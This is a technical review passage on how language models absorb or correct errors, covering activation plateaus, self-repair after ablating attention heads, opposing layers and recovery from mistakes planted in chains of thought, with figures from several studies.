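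They made each pair of directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ exactly perpendicular to each other and to the activation, then turned activations after layer 2 towards the mixture $\cos(\varphi)\, d_1 + \sin(\varphi)\, d_2$. The mixture is purely $d_1$ at $\varphi = 0$ and an even mix at 45 degrees. For each $\varphi$, they recorded the angle $\alpha(\varphi)$ by which they had to turn the activations for the median response over 30 short web texts to reach a fixed threshold. The threshold was half the smaller of the peak responses to $d_1$ alone and $d_2$ alone.

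To summarise the results they assumed that the response to a change $v$ depends on

$$\sum_i w_i\, |f_i \cdot v|^p,$$

where the $f_i$ are here the feature directions, each with a sensitivity $w_i$. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the sines of the breaking angles of the two pure directions, and let $s$ be the sine of a mixture's breaking angle. Plotting each mixture at $x = s\cos\varphi / s_1$ and $y = s\sin\varphi / s_2$ should then give points on the curve

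$$x^p + y^p = 1.$$

This curve is a superellipse. At $p = 2$ it is a circle, because each axis is scaled by its own breaking angle, and mixtures of directions break the plateau as easily as pure directions do. When $p$ is above 2, the curve bulges outwards and mixtures need a larger push. As $p$ grows, the curve approaches a square, where each direction has an independent threshold. For two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture needs a push $2^{1/2 - 1/p}$ times as large as either direction alone, measured by $\sin\alpha$. This factor is 1 at $p = 2$ and 1.12 at $p = 3$, approaching 1.41 as $p$ grows.

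The value 2 is special because it makes the sum a quadratic form, $v^\top A v$. The $d \times d$ matrix $A$ has at most $d$ independent axes, so the sum cannot single out many more than $d$ directions. For example, if three equally sensitive feature directions lie in a plane with their lines 60 degrees apart, the squares of a unit vector's projections onto them always add up to 1.5, so no direction stands out. If the sensitivities differ, some mixtures of strong features will have more effect than the weakest pure feature.

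The results for Gemma-2-9B appear below. The last column applies the formula for an even mixture to the median exponent.

| Type of direction | Mean $p$ (95% interval) | Median $p$ | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29 to 2.62) | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 (2.14 to 2.47) | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01 to 2.42) | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Random difference | 2.05 (2.00 to 2.10) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
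| Principal component | 2.03 (1.94 to 2.12) | 1.97 | −0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 (2.00 to 2.07) | 2.02 | 0.3% |

MELBO searches for directions with a large effect on later layers. Principal components are the directions along which activations vary most. The random differences are the strictest control because they are computed with the same averaging procedure as the contrastive directions, but on randomly paired prompts.

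The contrastive directions differ clearly from the controls, but the effect is small. A typical even mixture needs a push about 5 percent larger than a pure direction does, whereas it would need one 41 percent larger if the thresholds were fully independent. The MELBO interval barely excludes 2. The contrastive result held in five other models (Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B). It also held for other layers, thresholds, sources of text and measures of the response, with mean exponents between 2.24 and 2.63. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated 40 of the contrastive pairs towards random directions, the exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.

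They tested the method on toy networks with known features. Each network has two layers and 1,024 neurons and removes noise from inputs with 4, 8 or 16 times as many features as neurons, two of them active at a time. Along the true feature directions, $p$ was between 3 and 3.4. In one network, the plateau ended at a push of 4.1 to 4.3 along the pure directions, 4.7 along their even mixture and 5.9 along random directions. When the test directions only roughly matched the true ones (cosine similarity of about 0.8), $p$ fell to between 2.3 and 2.6. The exponents in language models may therefore be low because contrastive directions only approximate the real features.

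The toy network shows that the method detects error correction where it exists, but $p > 2$ could also have other causes. A modified form of Chan's objection applies here, because a model that switches its output when the evidence for a concept passes some threshold would give $p > 2$ even if it had fewer features than dimensions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mention two further possibilities. Training may have made the model generally robust, or real activations may lie on a curved surface to which later layers return nearby points, without using fixed feature directions. In preliminary work, they searched for directions with the highest possible $p$ and found some that did not otherwise behave like features. They therefore regard $p > 2$ as necessary but not sufficient for a feature direction.

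### Pushing the residual stream off its path

Heimersheim worked on all five plateau studies, so evidence from other groups is useful. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) treated the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B as a path through space, with one point before each attention and feed-forward block. They plotted the path on the plane spanned by the first two principal components of the activations. They then moved the stream to points on a grid covering the plane, at one of five layers, and followed it through the next 12 blocks.

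After displacements at layers 7, 15 and 23, the stream came back close to its usual path. After displacements at layer 0, the results varied greatly and the stream often ended far from that path. The results were worse still at layer 31, the last layer, where almost no computation remains to bring the stream back. This agrees with the finding that plateaus need many layers, but the layer 0 result does not, since displacements there leave the most layers for recovery. Recovery may fail at layer 0 because the vector there still mainly encodes the input word, so replacing it amounts to giving the model a different input. Fernando and Guitchounts nevertheless describe self-correction as strongest in the lower layers.

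The experiment used only one prompt, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." To move the stream to a point on the plane, Fernando and Guitchounts replaced the whole vector with the one corresponding to that point, which set all its other components to their average values. The return on the plane therefore concerns only two numbers out of 4,096 and does not show that the model recovered the prompt's specific content. Fernando and Guitchounts also say that such large jumps may not represent how the model responds to subtler changes.

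In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) used a gentler method on the chat version of the same model. They added a vector for a concept, such as "betrayal", to the tokens of a sentence and compared the resulting stream with that of an undisturbed run. Over the following layers, the part of the difference along the added vector shrank exponentially, and the cosine similarity between the two streams returned towards 1.

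The cosine similarity between the original and changed activations is weak evidence of correction, because the residual stream grows from layer to layer. If a change is as long as the original vector and at right angles to it, the similarity is 0.71. If the original part then grows tenfold while the change stays the same, the similarity rises to 0.995, although no layer has corrected anything. Growth does not explain the exponential decay, which was measured in absolute lengths. But that decay is not necessarily correction either, because a change can also shrink along its original direction when the layers convert it into something else.

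Another experiment by Hahami and colleagues suggests that this happens. They disturbed the model's activations on one of ten sentences and asked it which one. When they made the change at layer 2, the model chose the right sentence in up to 88 percent of trials, against 10 percent by chance. Later layers therefore still carried information about the disturbance while its original direction was fading. The result is compatible with partial correction but rules out complete erasure in those trials. Models can also compensate when researchers remove a whole component, an effect known as self-repair.

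### One forward pass is not a run

All these experiments concern one forward pass, and none shows that a model recovers over a long run. Within a pass, a plateau makes a small disturbance less likely to change the next token. If the token does change, later passes process it like any other input, and small changes can then grow from token to token.

A disturbance that alters only one token in 10,000 on average still has a 63 percent chance of altering at least one token in a run of 10,000. Many such changes would be harmless, like replacing a word with a synonym, but a plateau doesn't show which ones.

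Plateaus also surround real activations whether or not the text that produced them is correct. If a model has written 46 instead of 42, a small push to its activations towards the correct value would presumably fade too.

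## Compensation after part of a model is removed

Removing a component that contributed a lot to a model's prediction can leave the prediction almost unchanged, because later components compensate. Because of this self-repair, ablation can make an important component look unimportant. Self-repair also looks like error correction inside a single forward pass.

### Why ablation understates importance

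The residual stream is a sum, so each component's output adds some amount directly to a token's score. This amount is the component's direct effect. Its total effect is how much the score changes when the component is ablated and all later components respond. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because an ablation also removes information that later layers use. They tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect.

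Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure the gap as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

They ablated single attention heads, the units that make up an attention block, each with its own queries, keys and values. They usually replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text (resample ablation) rather than with zero. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the right token, but ablating it lowers that score by only 0.2. Self-repair is the actual change minus the change expected from removing the direct effect, or −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The ablation alone would suggest that the head had less than half of its true direct effect.

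### Backup heads, the Hydra effect and erasure

Rushing and Nanda credit the first observation of this compensation to Kevin Wang and colleagues, who studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to" with "Mary". A few attention heads, called name movers, copy the name to the output. When the researchers ablated them, other heads in later layers, which they named backup name movers, did some of the copying. They suspected the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network.

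McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation. When they ablated the attention block in layer 18, the one in layer 20 contributed more. They named this the Hydra effect. Compensation was strongest when they ablated middle layers, and later components then together restored about 70 percent of the lost score.

Some of the compensation came from feed-forward blocks that had been lowering the score of the most likely token and lowered it less after the ablation. McGrath and colleagues use a simple model to distinguish this effect from real replacement. One component normally outputs $x = u$, a later one adds $f$, and the result is $x + f$. Under erasure, the later component cancels the first, so $f = -x$ and the result is always 0. Under self-repair, $f$ is 0 when $x$ is intact and $u$ when $x$ is missing, so the result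 is always $u$. Setting $x$ to zero leaves the result unchanged in both cases, but only under self-repair does the later component act as a backup.

Rushing and Nanda extended the work from factual prompts to general text and from whole layers to single heads, in several model families. For many late heads, later parts of the network on average partly compensated when the head was removed, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens the score rose after the removal. Rushing and Nanda identified two mechanisms for this compensation, neither of which requires a backup component.

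One is normalization, which divides the final residual-stream vector by a factor $S$ proportional to its length. A head's output often points partly the same way as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the vector. The factor falls to $S'$, and the division now enlarges everything that remains. If nothing else responds,

$$\Delta\text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

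If the original score is 15, the direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, the score changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2 percent change in length therefore offsets more than half of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that, across many layers, the average contribution of normalization is around 30 percent of a head's direct effect, though they treat this figure as a rough indication.

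Their other mechanism is anti-erasure. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. Without the head, the neuron no longer subtracts, so the score falls by only 0.3 and the formula gives 0.7 of self-repair. A few neurons accounted for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, the single most active of the layer's 11,008 neurons offset at least a tenth of a head's direct effect in over 40 percent of the cases examined. The neurons responsible changed from prompt to prompt, and Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have one clear explanation.

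### Layers that oppose their neighbours

Components also oppose one another in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, recorded what each layer added to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens of text and computed the cosine similarity between the additions of different layers. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer's addition tended to oppose that of the layer just before it, with an average similarity of about −0.2. Layers that only built on one another should have similarities of zero or above. If the two additions are equal in magnitude, a similarity of −0.2 means that the second cancels a fifth of the first. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

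In 4,096 dimensions, independent random vectors have a similarity within about 0.016 of zero most of the time, so a similarity of −0.2 is far outside the range expected by chance. But two layers could oppose each other because both respond to something earlier. To test for a direct link, Patrawala and colleagues scaled one layer's addition between zero and twice its normal size before it reached the next layer. The next layer's opposition grew almost in proportion to the size of the addition. When they removed the addition, the next layer often added a vector in the direction of the missing one, which would have looked like a repair in an ablation study.

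The next layer opposes only some of what the previous layer adds. Patrawala and colleagues used a matrix to approximate the next layer's response to small changes, then examined the directions that made up most of what the previous layer added. In some directions, the response was close to −1 times the change, which cancels it almost completely, while in others it was about +0.5 times, which strengthens it. They suggest, but did not test, that a layer writes several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might write features for hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next might delete two of them.

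The effect was absent in Microsoft's Phi models and in GPT-2, so it cannot explain GPT-2's activation plateaus or the backup heads, which researchers first found in that model.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose a single explanation for most of these observations: some components always oppose others, and an ablation only releases that opposition. A plain ablation measures the model only before and after the removal, so it cannot distinguish a component that switches on after damage from one that always responds in proportion to the signal. They therefore varied the strength of the removed signal.

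Ahmad and colleagues had four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families) classify statements as true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted, so one was true and the other false. The researchers measured the verdict margin, which is the average score of the words for the right verdict minus the average score of the words for the wrong one. In each model, much of the verdict depended on one or two neurons. When the researchers replaced these core neurons' activations with those from the partner statement, the margin shrank by 53 to 57 percent.

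Let $a$ be a core neuron's activation on a statement and $a'$ its activation on the partner. With the midpoint $m = (a + a')/2$ and the difference $\Delta = a' - a$, the dose $\lambda$ sets the activation to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\Delta.$$

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint, where the neuron no longer distinguishes true from false, and a dose of −1 sets it to the partner's activation. Fixing the activation at any value $v$ is equivalent to a dose of $2(m - v)/\Delta$.

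Ordinary ablation can be a crude way to remove a signal. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to zero gives the true statement a dose of −2, which more than inverts the signal. The false statement gets a dose of +2, which doubles the signal the experimenter meant to remove. Replacing the activation with its average over the dataset gives a dose of about 0 on average, but Ahmad and colleagues found single pairs where the dose reached a size of 5.1. Resampling from a balanced set of true and false statements gives a dose near +1 or −1, depending on the draw. Uncontrolled doses may therefore explain some of the noise in earlier studies, although nobody has checked this on Rushing and Nanda's data, where the prompts are ordinary text and have no ready-made partners.

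### A counterweight that looks like a repair

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much other neurons and directions contributed at each dose. To find the contribution $E$ of a direction, they replaced its activation with its value on the partner statement, under the matching dose, and recorded how far the margin fell. A positive $E$ means that the direction supports the right verdict. Their law is a straight line:

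$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

The constant $\text{own}$ is what the direction contributes when the core is neutral, and $\gamma$ is its fixed response to the core's signal. Directions with positive $\gamma$, called relays, pass the signal on, while those with negative $\gamma$, called counterweights, oppose it.

The anti-erasure example fits this form. Suppose the core adds $\lambda$ to the margin, and a later neuron has $\text{own} = 0$ and $\gamma = -0.7$. In the intact model, at dose 1, the core adds 1 and the neuron subtracts 0.7, for a total of 0.3. At dose 0 both contribute nothing, so the neuron's contribution has risen by 0.7 and the total has fallen by 0.3 instead of 1. At dose −1 the core contributes −1, which favors the wrong verdict, and the neuron contributes +0.7, which favors the right one. An experimenter who saw only doses 1 and −1 would report that the neuron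 had switched from opposing the right verdict to supporting it, to replace the lost component, even though $\gamma$ was −0.7 throughout.

Measurements of a neuron in layer 27 of Qwen2.5-7B show the same pattern. For both true and false statements, $\text{own}$ is about −1.8 and $\gamma$ is −1.16. The line gives a contribution of −2.95 in the intact model, where the measured value is about −2.87. At the neutral dose the line gives −1.8, so an ablation that delivered the neutral dose would show the neuron restoring 1.16 of the lost margin. At dose −1 the line gives −0.63 and the measured value is about −0.5, so the neuron still opposes the right verdict, but less strongly.

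### How well the line holds

Ahmad and colleagues chose the directions from the models' weights, keeping those that most strongly promote or suppress words connected with truth and falsity. The core can influence 81 of them, and 68 of those had a slope reliably different from zero, including 52 counterweights and 16 relays. A different selection could give a different ratio. The count is based only on the slope, so some of the 68 directions may not respond to the core linearly.

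To test the shape of the response, they fitted each line at doses +1, 0 and −1, then measured at +½ and −½ without refitting. The lines predicted the new values with a median error of 9 percent of each direction's range and explained between 65 and 91 percent of the variance, depending on the model. This is evidence against a component that does nothing until the signal falls below some level. But joining neighbouring measurements predicted the held-out doses better than the straight lines did, and a quadratic curve did better still, so the responses are somewhat curved, though the curvature barely changes the slopes. The held-out values are also averages over roughly 500 pairs of statements, so they could look smooth even if a neuron switched on abruptly at a different dose for each pair.

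Beyond dose −1, activations leave their natural range and most responses flatten. Ahmad and colleagues claim the law only for doses between −1 and +1, and zero ablation can easily fall outside that range.

Two further results suggest that the slopes come from the models rather than the intervention. The same opposing neurons respond in the four models before instruction training. The slope also tends to be larger when what the core writes more closely matches what a direction reads (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). This match can be computed from the weights alone, but it does not give the slope's sign.

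These results come from one task with a one-word answer. For a second test, Ahmad and colleagues returned to GPT-2 small and the name-copying task, for which other researchers had identified the heads' roles. They varied the signal of two name movers and measured the responses of the ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the law, all as counterweights, and five of them were backup name movers. A head that earlier work had identified as suppressing the predicted token had by far the steepest slope, −0.89, while the five backup name movers had slopes between −0.02 and −0.13. Of the other three heads, two barely responded and one had a curved response, which became nearly straight when the researchers gave the suppressing head the same dose as the name movers.

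The true/false experiments by Ahmad and colleagues do not rule out the normalization mechanism. It explained at most 4.5 percent of the changes they examined, but they swapped activations instead of deleting them, and a swap does not necessarily shorten the residual stream. They also do not rule out that some components elsewhere are inactive in the intact model and switch on only after an ablation.

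### Whether a fixed opposition corrects errors

Of the five ways a run can survive an error, a counterweight most resembles restoring dynamics, because it neither detects errors nor holds a spare copy. But a counterweight shrinks everything the core writes, whereas Newton's method shrinks only the deviation from the root. With $\gamma = -0.7$, a core that writes 1.2 instead of 1 changes the net contribution from 0.30 to 0.36. The deviation falls from 0.2 to 0.06 but is still 20 percent of the signal.

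The counterweight can help if other components also carry the right answer. Suppose they add 2 to the margin. Without the counterweight, the core's error is 0.2 on a total of 3, or 6.7 percent. With it, the error is 0.06 on a total of 2.3, or 2.6 percent. A core that wrote a weaker signal would have the same effect. In both cases, the model becomes less sensitive to the core but loses part of the core's information.

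One Gemma neuron offsets the core's signal whether that signal is right or wrong. On true statements in the intact model, it lowers the margin by 1.42. When the core is inverted so that it pushes towards the wrong verdict, the neuron raises the margin by 0.47, from 1.08 to 1.55. Whether this offsetting improves accuracy depends on how often the core is wrong. Ahmad and colleagues used only statements that the models already judged correctly, so their data contain no cases in which a model's own wrong answer was corrected.

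By this standard, the selective opposition between neighbouring layers is a better candidate for error correction. It would improve the ratio of signal to error if the directions that a layer cancels mostly represent wrong candidates and the ones it strengthens mostly represent right ones. Patrawala and colleagues have shown that layers cancel some directions and strengthen others, but not that this favours the right candidates.

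### What remains for iterative inference

The dose law describes how components respond but does not explain why training would produce so much opposition. Rushing and Nanda discuss one possible reason, the iterative inference hypothesis. It holds that many layers treat the residual stream as a current guess at the output and reduce its difference from the true next token. On this account, later heads have little to add once a name mover has copied the name, but ablating the name mover leaves the name uncopied, so a later head copies it.

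At first sight, a fixed slope makes this story unnecessary. However, a component that fills whatever gap remains can also produce a straight line. If the job is complete at dose 1 and the component supplies a share $g$ of what is missing, its contribution is

$$E(\lambda) = g(1 - \lambda) = g - g\lambda,$$

which is the dose law with $\text{own} = g$ and $\gamma = -g$. Such a component contributes nothing in the intact model and $g$ when the core is neutral. A negative slope alone therefore cannot separate a backup from a counterweight that only opposes, but the constant can. In the Qwen and Gemma neurons described above, $\text{own}$ is negative, so they work against the right verdict even when the core is neutral and there is a gap to fill. One neuron in layer 24 of Mistral looks more like a backup, with $\text{own} = 0.095$ and $\gamma = -0.093$. By its fitted line, it contributes almost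 nothing until the core's signal weakens.

Further evidence for the hypothesis comes from an experiment in which Rushing and Nanda added a head's output back into its input. Some heads then contributed less, in proportion to the amount added, as expected if the output signals that a job is done, but others contributed more. The backup name movers also copy names in some ordinary text, and they do so in the name-copying task when they receive the input that the name movers normally get. They can therefore do the job themselves, which a component that only offsets other components' outputs might not be able to do. Against the hypothesis, Rushing and Nanda saw no sign of self-repair for heads that attend to the previous token or continue repeated sequences, and they note that some circuits are too complex for several layers to duplicate.

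Iterative inference may therefore describe only some of the layers. *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad et al., 2025) divides the forward pass into four stages, and repeated refinement of features is only one of them. In the last stage, the model suppresses irrelevant features. The guess also doesn't always improve from layer to layer. *Wrong Before Right* (Deng, 2026) describes a "wrong-dip" in chat models, in which the guess gets worse between 25 and 90 percent of the way through the layers, before a late recovery.

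## Recovery from errors planted in a chain of thought

Once a wrong number is in the text, not just in the activations, a model can recover only by writing something that replaces the number or doesn't rely on it. The best-known early evidence suggested that language models were bad at this.

### Asking a model to review its answer

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models a question, told them to review their answer for problems, and then asked the question again with the review in the context. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5 percent to 91.5 after one round of review and to 89.0 after two. Llama 2's fell from 62.0 to 36.5. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8 to 38.1 percent after one round. Huang and colleagues think the wrong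 options in these questions often look relevant enough that a request for review pushes the model towards one of them.

Earlier papers had reported gains from similar procedures. Some of them used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model could not change an answer that was already right. With this help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9 to 84.3 percent. Without it, accuracy fell because the model changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a critical survey of this literature, links successful self-correction to reliable feedback from outside the model and to large-scale fine-tuning.

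All of this concerns a separate review of a finished answer. The model is asked to look for problems whether or not there are any, so the request gives it no information about the answer. When a model corrects itself mid-generation, nobody has asked it to. It writes "wait" or a different number while continuing its own text, and whether it does so can depend on whether something is wrong.

### How training could produce mid-generation correction

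Published text contains few examples of a mistake followed by its correction, because people who notice a mistake while writing usually delete it. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested the effect of including mistakes and their corrections in training data. They trained models from scratch on computer-generated word problems in which quantities depend on one another. For example, the number of backpacks in a school might depend on how many film studios it has. The typical mistake is to start computing a quantity before its inputs are known.

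Models trained only on correct solutions already carried an internal signal that they had named a quantity too early. Ye and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input, to predict whether the quantity the model had just named was ready to compute. The probe was right 99 percent of the time overall, and it caught about 60 percent of the rare cases where the model had named a quantity too early. Ye and colleagues attribute the delay in this signal to attention, which has to cover every quantity in the problem before the model writes a name but can focus on one afterwards.

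Detection alone helped little. When a program deleted the sentences the probe flagged and let the model try again, accuracy on problems longer than any in the training data rose from 78 to 80 percent. Ye and colleagues then trained new models on solutions with false starts, each followed by a marker that retracts it. With a 50 percent chance of a false start at every step, and the same total amount of training text, accuracy on these longer problems reached about 95 percent. Models trained with a 20 percent chance of false starts made few of their own, retracting something less than 0.3 times per problem on average, because a correct step was still the most likely continuation.

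Adding the skill later was harder. Ye and colleagues used the same data to fine-tune a model that had already finished training on correct solutions. With LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes only a small number of parameters, accuracy barely improved. Updating all the weights worked, but it took as much text as the original training.

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to correct planted errors often failed to correct their own. They fine-tuned models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles, planting errors in a fifth of the solutions and following each error with an admission and the correct step. On Sudoku, the resulting Qwen2.5 model recognised 94 percent of planted errors but only 8 percent of the errors that Qwen2.5 makes by itself after training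 on clean solutions. The corresponding figures for Gemma 3 on multiplication were 83 and 20 percent. Even when a model recognised its own error, it often wrote the same wrong step again.

The planted errors were fairly realistic. For multiplication, Wu and colleagues checked 100 natural errors per model and found that their error generator could reproduce at least 95 of them exactly. They conclude that natural errors depend on context in a way that planted ones don't. After a natural error, whatever in the text made the wrong step look likely is presumably still there when the model should notice the mistake.

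Reinforcement learning on verifiable answers avoids this mismatch. The model writes many solutions to a problem with a known answer, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. If a solution contains a mistake, then a "wait", then the right answer, training reinforces the recovery along with the rest, and the mistake is one the model really makes. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, point to DeepSeek's R1-Zero, where this kind of training produced self-checking directly in a base model. DeepSeek then passed the behaviour on to models as small as 1.5 billion parameters by training them on a larger model's output. Wu and colleagues offer their own negative result as a reason why reinforcement learning works better, but they did not train a model that way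 for comparison. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) reports better recovery from early mistakes when training attempts start partway through failed solutions.

Garg and Beck (2026) found in *Spontaneous Context Restoration* that small transformers could often continue corrupted number sequences correctly, even though they had been trained only on clean ones.

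### Nine reasoning models and seven disturbances

Reasoning models, which companies train to write a long chain of thought before answering, are much better at finding errors than GPT-4 was. Von Recum and colleagues compared them on a benchmark where a model must find the first wrong step in reasoning it did not write. On multi-step arithmetic, GPT-4 found it in 44 percent of cases and OpenAI's o3 in 91 percent. But the gain is uneven. On word sorting, the reasoning model R1-Distill-Llama-70B scored 29 percent, below GPT-4's 35 percent.

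Their main experiment tested recovery. Nine open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters first solved each problem on their own. Von Recum and colleagues then cut the chain of thought at 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of its length, altered it, and let the same model continue eight times. They used seven alterations:

- a step written by another model, or a paraphrase of the whole chain so far, both of which should be harmless;
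- random characters scattered through the last step, or a Wikipedia paragraph in its place;
- a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, or the opening of a chain of thought about an unrelated topic.

The experiment used 600 math, 231 science and 326 logic problems and produced about 2.9 million continuations. In most conditions the models recovered on nearly every problem, with recovery defined as at least five right answers out of eight. Alterations early in the chain did more damage than later ones, and the smallest model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, recovered least often. When von Recum and colleagues planted up to five wrong steps one after another, with reasoning in between, the recovery rates of the two strongest models (EXAONE-Deep-32B and QwQ-32B) stayed above 99 percent.

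Recovery depended mostly on which model continued the chain. Von Recum and colleagues altered chains at the 30 percent point and sometimes had a different model continue them. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B recovered on 65 to 68 percent of problems and QwQ-32B on 97 to 99 percent, regardless of which model had started the chain.

These high rates come from a favourable sample, because von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that every model had already solved. This selection excludes most failures that would have happened without the alterations, but it also excludes problems near the limit of a model's ability, where a model working alone would make most of its errors. Some of the smallest model's failures may still have nothing to do with the alterations, because one correct solution does not prove that a model would succeed five times out of eight undisturbed.

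### What doubt does

In unaltered chains, 15.3 percent of sentences expressed doubt about the reasoning so far. The share jumped right after an alteration, more for noise and misleading text than for harmless changes, and returned to normal within about five sentences. After receiving an invented fact about multiplying by 9, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and then gave the correct relation from the problem. It also wrote "wait" after a correct step from another model, then checked the step and accepted it.

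Doubt was only slightly more common in chains that ended with the right answer, so it is a weak predictor of recovery. Adding the word "Wait" after the alteration is a more direct test. On the logic problems, this raised the recovery rate by 20.5 percentage points after an early unrelated opening, but by about one point or less after a wrong step or an invented fact. The word seems to help most when a model has lost track of the problem altogether. The models already recovered from most of the planted mistakes without it, which left little room for improvement.

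Recovery also takes extra text. Inserting a Wikipedia paragraph lengthened the chains by 218 to 239 percent on average, depending on where it was inserted and not counting the paragraph itself. Much of that average comes from two models, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, whose chains grew by 665 percent, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, whose chains grew by 625 percent. The other seven averaged 110 percent. Phi's chains also grew by about 400 percent after a harmless step from another model, so their extra length is a poor measure of how much text recovery takes. Actual mistakes added much less text. After an invented fact, the median model wrote 20 percent more than in its original solution.

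### A model's own words and someone else's

Silver and colleagues found far lower recovery rates. They let a model write the first 100 tokens of a solution, had another model (Llama 3.1 405B) introduce an error, and let the first model finish. In one problem, a worker earns 1.2 times her normal $10 an hour for overtime. The altered text used 1.5 instead and calculated a rate of $15. Llama 3.3 70B then noted that the problem gives 1.2, and corrected the rate to $12.

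This kind of repair was common only in the larger models. On GSM8K, the small Command R7B solved 88.0 percent of problems normally and 10.8 percent when the opening of its own reasoning contained an error. Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model, fell from 96.4 to 43.1 percent, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 fell from 96.4 to 89.3 percent.

In a second version, all models continued from the same altered openings, which another model had written. This made little difference for most of them. But QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that solved 95.2 percent of the problems with no planted error, solved 66.4 percent after an error in its own text and only 24.0 percent after one in the other model's text. R1 still solved 87.0 percent with the other model's text. After examining QwQ's answers, Silver and colleagues concluded that it started checking itself only when the opening was in a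 familiar style. The paraphrasing result of von Recum and colleagues is consistent with this, since a change of style alone also made models check less and fail more.

Besides style, it matters whose turn in the conversation the error appears in. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and defined the blind spot as

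$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}.$$

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when an error is planted in its own text instead of the user's message. For example, a model that corrects 80 percent of errors in user messages but 28 percent in its own text has a blind spot of 65 percent. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4's blind spot was 41.4 percent. These models could fix the errors when they came from the user, but mostly didn't when the same errors appeared in their own text.

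Tsui attributes this to training data. The median example contains no correction words, such as "wait" or "however", in five common fine-tuning datasets, but 30 and 170 in two datasets written by reasoning models. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of corrections shrank the blind spot by 76.0 percent, and adding "Wait" after the error, without any training, shrank it by 89.3 percent. Adding "Wait" had a much smaller effect on von Recum's reasoning models, probably because they already write it unprompted.

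Differences in training and testing may explain why Tsui found that fine-tuning helped, while Ye and Wu found that it did little. Ye's models had never seen a correction before fine-tuning, whereas Tsui's had trained on a large part of the internet. Tsui also measured the improvement on errors that the models had not made themselves, and Wu's fine-tuned models did well on those too.

### Types of error and size of model

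*Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026), which includes the most recent models in these studies, tested 13 models on partial solutions to GSM8K problems. The solutions were altered in five ways, with 100 problems for each alteration. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points compared with an unaltered partial solution. The last column gives the estimated change in robustness (accuracy with the alteration divided by accuracy without it) for a model ten times as large.

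| Alteration | Average loss | Ministral 3B | GPT 5.2 | Change per tenfold size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result in an equation | 18.0 | 58 | 7 | +0.194 |
| Result in a different unit | 8.6 | 33 | 8 | +0.065 |
| False claim credited to the problem's author | 2.8 | 7 | 0 | +0.026 |
| Missing steps | 2.2 | 15 | 0 | +0.031 |
| Irrelevant extra text | 0.4 | 6 | 0 | +0.006 |

Wrong arithmetic does the most damage to small models, and it is also the type of error that larger size helps with most. With a wrong equation in the partial solution, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 99 percent and Gemini 3 Flash 98, each one point higher than without it. GPT 5.2 fell from 99 to 92. With only 100 problems, a difference of a few points can be chance. The size estimates are also rough, because Aravindan and Kejriwal had to guess the parameter counts of the closed models.

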